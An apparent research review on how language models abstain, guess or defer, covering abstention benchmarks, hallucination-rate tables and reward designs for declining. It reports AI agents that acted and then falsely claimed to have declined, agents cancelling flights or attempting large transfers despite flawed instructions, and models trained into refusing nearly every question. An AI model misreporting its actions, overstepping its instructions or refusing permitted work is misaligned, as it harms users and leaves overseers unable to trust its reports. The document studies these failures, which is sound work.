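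Many questions that a language model should decline are of a familiar kind. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give her dog, which has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. Questions about doses are common, but this one has no answer without the dog's weight. Other questions assume something false, or ask about events that happened after the model was trained. The model has to notice the flaw in the question, and measuring how unusual the question is would not help it do so.

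### Four signals of uncertainty

The simplest signal is the confidence a model states when the user asks how sure it is. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several papers that found such statements unreliable and found that they generalise poorly to new tasks. They also cite work from 2022 that found stated confidence was better calibrated in larger models, given the right prompt.

A second signal is the probability the model assigns to its own words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 5-token answer has a probability of 59% and a 50-token answer 0.5%. The model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same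 advice, such as "split B" and "separate the busbars at B".

Agreement between repeated answers avoids both problems. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the semantic entropy,

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers with meaning *i*. If six of ten answers recommend B and four recommend C, H is 0.97 bits. If all ten recommend B, it is zero. The count of agreeing answers that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used is a simpler version of the same idea.

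Agreement among a model's answers shows only that the model is consistent. In Saketos and colleagues' tests on medical questions, even unanimous answers were often wrong. The method can fail completely when information is missing. If a model always assumes that the dog weighs 20 kilograms, it will answer "100 milligrams" every time, and the semantic entropy will be zero.

The fourth signal comes from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a question. Researchers record them for many answerable and unanswerable questions, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues, whom Kirichenko and colleagues cite, found information about answerability in the hidden states of overconfident models. A probe can detect a flaw that the answer doesn't mention, but it needs access to the model's internals, which hospitals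 that rent a model over the internet usually lack. It can also fail on questions unlike its training examples.

### Questions with no definite answer

AbstentionBench tests whether models decline without any such help. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones, and covers six reasons to abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
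- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers kept only the final sentence. For example, "A crate holds 12 bottles. How many bottles are in five crates?" would become "How many bottles are in five crates?" A model passes if it says it can't answer, points out the missing fact, or answers with suitable caveats. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

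None of the 20 models was reliable across all the datasets. Some were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but on MediQ, a set of medical questions, models recognised almost none of the cases where they should have abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, on average, the larger models were hardly better at abstaining when they should. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to be better at abstaining on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse at abstaining on questions about recent events.

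Models trained to reason step by step before they answer did worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two of these models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Letting one model reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, models often invented one and then solved the completed problem.

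The 24% doesn't establish that reasoning must make abstention worse, because it comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and giving OpenAI's o1 more reasoning effort had mixed effects. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when the prompt described the situations in which they should abstain, with no significant increase in unnecessary abstentions. A company can easily add such a prompt, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves models' underlying ability to reason about uncertainty.

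### Doubts that never reach the answer

A reasoning model can identify a problem and still give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt when the judge read the models' reasoning as well as their final answers. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models could recognise flawed questions, such as mathematics problems that lack a necessary condition, but still failed to abstain. Their method, which monitors the model while it works and intervenes before it answers, significantly raised the abstention rate without harming the model's reasoning on other problems.

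More knowledge would not fix an advisor that mentions a missing fact in its reasoning and then makes a recommendation anyway. A second check could read the reasoning and withhold the recommendation in such cases, but it would also cause false alarms. In AbstentionBench, counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions led to more mistaken abstentions, particularly for a model whose training encouraged it to keep writing "Wait" and criticising its own work. Reasoning text may also misrepresent how the model arrived at its answer, so a lack of written doubt is weak evidence that the answer is sound.

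### How often the newest models guess

The best recent figures on guessing concern factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, asks questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. It measures

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

The company calls this the hallucination rate. It leaves out right answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer half the times it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

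The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra below comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The other figures follow from the models' published accuracy, rates and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones). They are approximate and count partial answers as declined.

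| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | about 57% | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly, but it has the best net score of any model because it fails on so few. A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model is good, either. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

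Which model is best depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer instead loses 10 points and declining loses 2, as in the control-room example, Fable 5.2 would lose about 140 points over 100 questions, Opus 5.5 just over 200, and the two Gemini models about 120 each. Carbon does better than Fable 5.2 once a wrong answer is about four times as bad as declining.

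The two Gemini models have the same total loss because, per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 10 more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones. The additional answers are right about 80% of the time, which is the break-even point at those penalties. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from greater knowledge and how much from greater willingness to answer, or how many of the declined questions each model would have answered correctly.

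The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can change the rate. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Argon's top setting is "high", according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), while the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max", so the table does not compare equal amounts of reasoning. A company should look for results at the setting it will use.

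Rates have both risen and fallen between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at max effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October the company replaced some of the questions, so earlier and later scores are not directly comparable. On the new set, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, and its successor's is 59%.

### Agents that should stop

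An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. It may discover a reason to stop only after it has already changed something. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In one version of each task, everything is in order and the agent should proceed. The other version is the same except for a single flaw, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

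An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always proceeds or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%, so a model can't score well just by being cautious. The table gives an invented control-room example of each of the eight kinds of flaw, with the average share of pairs that the 17 tested models passed.

| Flaw | Control-room example | Pairs passed |
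|---|---|---|
| *Visible before the agent starts* | | |
| Missing parameter | "Split the substation", without saying which one | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Relieve the line", when two different switches would do it | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | "Split B, but leave B's connections unchanged" | 33% |
| High stakes | Cutting power to a city to relieve a slight overload | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | No tool can operate the switch in question | 67% |
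| *Discovered along the way* | | |
| Tool failure | The grid simulator returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two meters disagree about the flow on a line | 28% |
| Emergent risk | A check reveals a repair crew on the line | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, a statistical tie for first place. The average was 45.7%. Models proceeded with 80.6% of the sound tasks but stopped on only 59.1% of the flawed ones. If the two abilities were unrelated, a typical model would do both in about 48% of pairs (80.6% × 59.1%), close to the actual 45.7%. How well a model does the work is therefore a weak predictor of whether it will stop when it should.

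The models were better at detecting missing tools than contradictory information. A failed tool returns an obvious error message, but to detect a conflict between two plausible meter readings, the model has to compare them and determine that the difference matters. In one task, an agent had to confirm that a document was the approved 2024 version, but the document's own data gave 2024 and an official register gave 2025.

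Liu and colleagues sorted what happened in the flawed tasks into four outcomes:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent stopped and said so.
- In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but never said that it was declining.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have declined.

In the second outcome, the user can't tell what the silence means. The last outcome is rare but the most dangerous, because the user believes that nothing has happened. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because it didn't hold enough money.

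In tasks where the flaw became apparent partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Some agents may have overlooked it. Others mentioned the problem and carried on, much as reasoning models express doubt and then answer anyway. For example, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking material as confidential and under embargo, then produced the material.

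Later Claude and Gemini models improved mainly because they stopped more often when they should have, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. All the models tested predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores may understate what the best models can do now. Each model attempted each task only once, and a language model wrote the tasks, although three human reviewers rated 94–98% of a sample as well designed.

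### From test questions to operational advice

A model's guessing rate on factual questions matters most for an advisor that answers from memory, for example about drug interactions. The control-room advisor depends on live readings. Its main risks are missing readings, contradictory readings, and readings that don't determine the right action. AbstentionBench covers some of these risks and AgentAbstain covers more.

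Results on one test may not predict results on another. GPT-4o was one of the two best models on average in AbstentionBench, but it came last of 17 in AgentAbstain. Even when only tasks it could complete were counted, it stopped least often on the flawed versions, so a general weakness at using tools doesn't explain the result. The comparison is imperfect because most of the other models in AgentAbstain were much newer. Still, a good score on AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions would have been a poor reason to trust GPT-4o as an agent.

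An advisor can't take actions itself, so it avoids the worst failures in AgentAbstain, but it probably shares the tendency behind them. In half of the tasks, the agent only had to look things up and report. Models correctly declined 61.8% of the flawed tasks of this kind and 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something. An advisor may therefore overlook contradictory evidence about as often as an agent does, though the operator has a chance to catch the mistake.

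Under Chow's rule, the abstention threshold should rise as errors become more harmful, but the same two figures show that these models barely distinguished between writing a report and changing a record. A designer therefore needs to set the threshold outside the model, for instance by requiring a second check before any recommendation that would be hard to reverse.

Planted flaws are also simpler than many real reasons to decline. Each flawed task has one definite defect, and an expert who saw it would agree that the agent should stop. In the Wednesday evening case, the instruction and the readings are fine, but the advisor has to judge that a 50% chance of being right is too low for an operator who could phone the weather service. The scores in these tests don't take into account what the user could have done alone.

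Newer tests more closely resemble operational decisions. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis includes decisions about invoices and other documents, tool use, and difficult multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. It also tests whether a decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. An advisor that recommended whichever option came first would have no real basis for its recommendation.

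A grid company could apply the paired method to its own cases before relying on any of these scores. It could take 100 past cases that the advisor should be able to handle, then make a second version of each with one important reading missing or contradictory. An advisor that recommends the right action in 90 of the originals and declines 60 of the altered cases handles both versions correctly in 50 to 60 pairs. The company could learn from the failed pairs which readings the advisor ignores, and have its software check for those readings before asking the model for a recommendation.

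## Does training produce calibrated deferral?

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model learns to decline therefore depends on how the program scores declining.

In the most common scheme, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so guessing never loses. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining still earns 0. Answering with probability *p* of being right then earns

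*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

on average, which is more than 0 only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. This is Chow's rule with a different zero point. In the control room, where an error costs 10 and abstaining costs 2, a right recommendation is 2 better than abstaining and a wrong one is 8 worse. That makes *k* equal to 4 and the threshold 80%, as before.

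### Why common tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this incentive explains why language models still guess. Their argument, first set out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), begins with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, cause errors at this stage even if the text contains no mistakes. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

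Later training could teach the model to decline these questions. But developers compare models on tests that mostly give no credit for declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave none, while the tenth might score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy score, but GPT-5-mini is the better model if a wrong answer loses more than about a twelfth of the points that a right answer earns.

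Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard under different scoring rules. Four leading models of early 2026 answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if the answers were inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, however, Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and decline when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, a version of the safeguard improved scores at every penalty they tried, including zero, where it chose the better of the two answers instead of declining.

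The proof that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much this grading causes models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them in an experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure things that exist with questions about things that don't. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs. The safeguard experiment shows what a developer would gain by ignoring errors, but it doesn't show that any developer trained a model that way. Current models also decline hard factual questions at very different rates, even though their developers face the same leaderboards.

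The proposed remedy has limits too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess". *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) instead proposes that every test report calibration alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that calibration alone is not enough, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

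### Training a classifier to defer

An advisor that picks from a fixed list of actions is a classifier, and its designers can build the option of declining into the training loss. When the advisor declines, the loss is either a fixed amount or, in learning to defer, the loss from the answer a person gives instead.

These losses are difficult to minimise directly because training adjusts a network in tiny steps, and a tiny step rarely changes a decision from "answer" to "defer". The loss therefore usually stays the same, so training can't tell which direction would reduce it. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model produces the best deferral rule.

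Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more answer on the list. For each training case, the loss is

−log *p*(right action) − 1{the person was right} × log *p*(defer).

The training loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the right action, and also to "defer" whenever the person got the case right. Suppose B is right in 75% of similar cases, C in 25%, and the person in 80%. The loss is lowest when the three probabilities are in the ratio 75 : 25 : 80, which gives 42% to B, 14% to C and 44% to "defer". The system defers because "defer" has the highest probability, and this is the correct choice because the person is right more often than B is.

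Adding a penalty for the person's time can cause underfitting, in which the model fails to learn even its training cases well. In the general version of this loss, each option's weight is the highest loss of any option minus that option's loss. Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 1, and deferring has a loss of 0.1, plus 1 if the person is wrong. When the person is wrong, deferring has the highest loss, 1.1, so the right action gets a weight of 1.1 and every wrong action gets 0.1. With four actions, the loss trains the model to give the right one 79% of the probability. With 100 actions, that falls to 10%. The right action still has the largest share, so the consistency proof holds, but a network with limited data may not learn well from such a weak signal.

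Designers can avoid this by training the classifier first and then the deferral rule. Montreuil develops one-stage and two-stage methods and studies how to attack and defend deferral systems.

### Refusal data and three-valued rewards

Teaching a language model to decline usually starts with examples. In a method called R-Tuning, developers find questions the model can't answer, label them "I don't know", and train the model to reproduce those labels. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built such a dataset by asking the model each question 256 times and relabelling the question only if every answer was wrong, so a question the model got right even once counted as known.

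They compared this with a three-valued reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table below shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it answered from memory. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
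| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Examples of right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Examples including refusals (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning and the three-valued reward made the model decline about equally often, but with very different results. After R-Tuning, the model was no more reliable when it answered than before any training. Training on right answers alone left it even less reliable, so R-Tuning's refusals prevented errors, but not enough to make up for the damage that this kind of training did to its answers. A second model, from the Qwen family, refused 79% of questions after R-Tuning, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%.

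The three-valued reward works because training compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. If the model produces one refusal and one wrong answer, both score −1 under the two-valued reward, so training favours neither. Under the three-valued reward, the refusal scores higher than the wrong answer and becomes more likely. If the other answer is right, the refusal scores lower and becomes less likely.

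#### Raising the penalty

A penalty of 1 makes declining worthwhile only below 50% confidence. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each of several penalties. These are the results on difficult mathematics problems, with scores per 100 problems calculated from them:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 10 |
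|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Training with each of the two penalties worked best when the test used the same penalty. The penalty of 1 was well worth using, because the model gave up only one right answer for every five errors it avoided. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 made the model give up about seven right answers for each further error it avoided, which is worthwhile only when errors are very harmful.

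Higher penalties for wrong answers can make training collapse. On logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, a model trained with a penalty of 20 declined everything. A model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly did the same. Around step 80 of training, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles. That fell to 10% by step 300, but it still declined more than 95% of the harder ones. A penalty of 20 makes answering worthwhile only above 95% confidence. A model that has not yet reached that accuracy on any puzzle does best by always declining, and it then produces no right answers to learn from.

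Even a small reward for declining can teach an agent to refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes agents that search for information before they answer. When refusing earned 0.05, an agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of questions. If wrong answers earned nothing, that reward would have justified refusing only when the agent was less than 5% confident. Agents trained on examples of refusals refused too rarely, with rates stuck at around 10–13%.

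### Rewarding a correct explanation

A refusal is more useful if it identifies what is missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded this directly in a model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

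| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small language model judged whether each explanation matched a reference. The researchers also trained versions that left out one part of the method:

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and explained correctly |
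|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| No worked examples before reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

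With the full method, this small model declined a larger share of unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, which declined 52.2% of them. But five examples in the prompt produced most of the gain without any training. Apparently the model could already recognise many of these questions and only had to be shown that declining was acceptable. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) changed when reasoning models abstained by training them for only ten steps on a single unanswerable problem.

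The version without worked examples shows that a model can learn to decline without learning to identify why it should. It declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, almost as many as the full method, but gave the right reason in only about one refusal in eight. Counting only refusals would make the two versions look nearly equal, but they are very different for a nurse who needs the reason to know which measurement to take.

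Removing the penalty for unnecessary refusals produced the most refusals on unanswerable questions, but the model also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. Liang and colleagues say their method preserves performance on answerable questions. It does compared with the untrained model, but the full method, which includes the penalty, was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions.

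These rewards also teach only one kind of abstention. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes questions that have no answer from questions whose answer the model doesn't know. In Abstain-R1, a wrong answer to an answerable question earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so a model that recognises a question as answerable but doesn't know the answer scores best by guessing. An advisor trained this way might abstain when a meter reading is missing, but still guess when the readings are complete and the case is beyond its ability.

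### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach leaves the decision to decline until later and trains the model to state how likely it is to be right. The reward needs to be highest when the stated confidence *s* matches the true probability *p*, a property that defines a proper scoring rule. RLCR, a method that *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* describes and tests, uses

reward = *c* − (*s* − *c*)²,

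where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20 and stating 0% earns nothing. An accurately stated probability *p* earns *p*² on average, so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

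This reward is closely related to the penalties above. Suppose a system shows the model's answer only if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A shown answer earns 1 − *t* if it is right and loses *t* if it is wrong. These are the earlier scores for the matching penalty, divided by 1 + *k*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains the model for every penalty at once, and the user can choose the threshold afterwards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several ways of weighting the thresholds on competition mathematics. Equal weights gave the best calibration overall.

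Even a calibrated model may not give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, so *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* introduces RLSR, which rewards that ordering. Training pools 1,536 answers, 32 to each of 48 questions, and ranks them by stated confidence. Each answer has a weight that rises with its rank, which is added to the reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong. In a pool of four, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so an error on the most confident answer would be penalized about eight times as heavily as one on the least confident.

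The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several texts. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower values are better for both calibration error and AURC.

| Reward | Calibration error, familiar questions | AURC, familiar questions | AURC, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
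| Right answers only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Accurate confidence (RLCR) | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Ordering (RLSR) | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

RLCR gave by far the best calibration and RLSR the best ordering. On familiar questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, the RLCR model stated an average confidence of 45% when right and 39% when wrong, a gap too small to support a useful threshold. The RLSR model stated averages of 89% and 52%.

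RLSR's confidence figures are not probabilities, though. The average reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right is (2*p* − 1) times its weight, so stating higher confidence increases the average reward whenever *p* is above 50%, whether it is 55% or 95%. An operator who read the model's "89%" as a probability would be relying on a number that the training pushes upwards. The company would first have to convert these figures to probabilities using past cases with known outcomes.

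### Does the training carry over to unfamiliar questions?

The last column of the table covers six sets of questions unlike those in the training. RLSR also improved the ordering there, but RLCR made it slightly worse than no training, and its calibration error rose from 0.05 to 0.23. With mathematics as the training data instead, both methods improved the ordering on unfamiliar questions. Rewarding only right answers made the ordering worse in both experiments.

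A harder test used medical exam questions, which the models trained with the three rewards answered correctly 57–59% of the time. For each model, the researchers looked for a confidence threshold that gave at least 75% accuracy on one half of the questions, then applied it to the other half. The model trained only for right answers had no such threshold. The other two did, and on the second half the RLCR model got 13 of 18 answers right (72.2%) and the RLSR model got 30 of 38 (78.9%). These are too few answers to show which model is more reliable, or that RLSR's true accuracy is above 75%. The RLSR model also answered only 3% of the questions, and an advisor that declines the other 97% would be of little use on a ward.

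Abstain-R1's gains were smaller on new tests too. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose by 59 percentage points on a test the researchers built from the same sources as the worked examples. They rose by only 10 and 9 points on two tests the model had never seen, although on one of these it already declined 82% before training. Mohamadi and colleagues report that the trade-off between errors and refusals held when they trained on one set of medical exam questions and tested on another, but the two sets are similar.

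Most of this evidence comes from questions with a definite answer or an objectively missing fact, because a program has to score millions of responses. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) makes this point about six earlier methods, including TruthRL and Abstain-R1. Operational advice often can't be checked against a known answer. A grid company could score recommendations with a simulator, but training would teach the model nothing about floods unless the simulator represented them correctly.

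### Does the model follow a changed penalty?

An operator might want bolder advice on a quiet afternoon than during a storm. The easiest way to arrange that would be to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), for example, gives the scores for right, wrong and refused answers in its prompts. If refusing scores 0, its four settings imply confidence thresholds for answering that range from 11% to 89%.

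Models have mostly ignored instructions that state a penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models on mathematics, science and medical questions with penalties of up to 100, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found almost no change in abstention or in stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide made no difference. Kalai and colleagues found that four models declined more SimpleQA questions as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models in these studies are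 all older than the current leaders.

Training on varied penalties helped only a little. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with a penalty that changed from question to question and appeared in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points between models trained separately. A model trained at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better overall. They suggest that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training.

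A more reliable method is to ask the model for its confidence and let ordinary software apply the threshold. Wang and colleagues tried this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, at penalties of 10 and above, and the scores of all ten models improved. GPT-5-mini's average, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Every model still scored below zero because their stated confidence was far too high. An external threshold solves the problem of models ignoring instructions, but it still needs calibrated confidence.

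### From calibrated confidence to calibrated deferral

Each of these language-model rewards gives the model the same score for declining whether an expert or a beginner takes over, and whether or not that person can do better on the particular case.

Mohamadi and colleagues show how much this matters in an experiment that passes declined mathematics problems from one model to another. Each problem goes first to the model trained with a penalty of 10, then, if that model declines, to the one trained with a penalty of 5, and so on down. After four models, the system had answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, leaving 4.6% unanswered. Passing these last problems to the model trained with no penalty added 1.4 percentage points of right answers and 3.1 of wrong ones. The four models had good reason to decline these problems, but the last model answered them and was right only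 about a third of the time.

An operator can also turn an abstention into an answer by asking the same model again. On the logic puzzles, repeating a declined question up to 64 times cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong or unusable responses also rose, from 3% to 7%.

With human users, the right penalty depends on the user. In the earlier control-room example, the best threshold was 60% for the less accurate operator and 85% for the more accurate one. A three-valued reward would need a penalty of 1.5 to produce the first threshold and about 5.7 to produce the second. A model trained at a penalty of 3 would decline too often for the less accurate operator and too rarely for the more accurate one.

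A reward for deferral could instead give each abstention the score of the person's own answer to that case, minus a penalty for their effort. The model would then learn Bansal and colleagues' threshold, except that the person's accuracy could vary from case to case. Training would require people's unaided answers to thousands of the questions the model is trained on, which the methods above don't use. Montreuil has tested learning to defer with language models on extractive question answering, where the answer is a passage in a supplied text.

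Even a model trained this way would learn when to defer based on the skills of the people in its training data, so it would need retraining if the hospital hired nurses with different skills. It would also not account for whether staff follow its advice. It is more practical to train the model to state calibrated confidence, estimate separately how well the current staff decide with and without advice, and let software compare the two. The hospital could then update its estimates of the staff without retraining the model.
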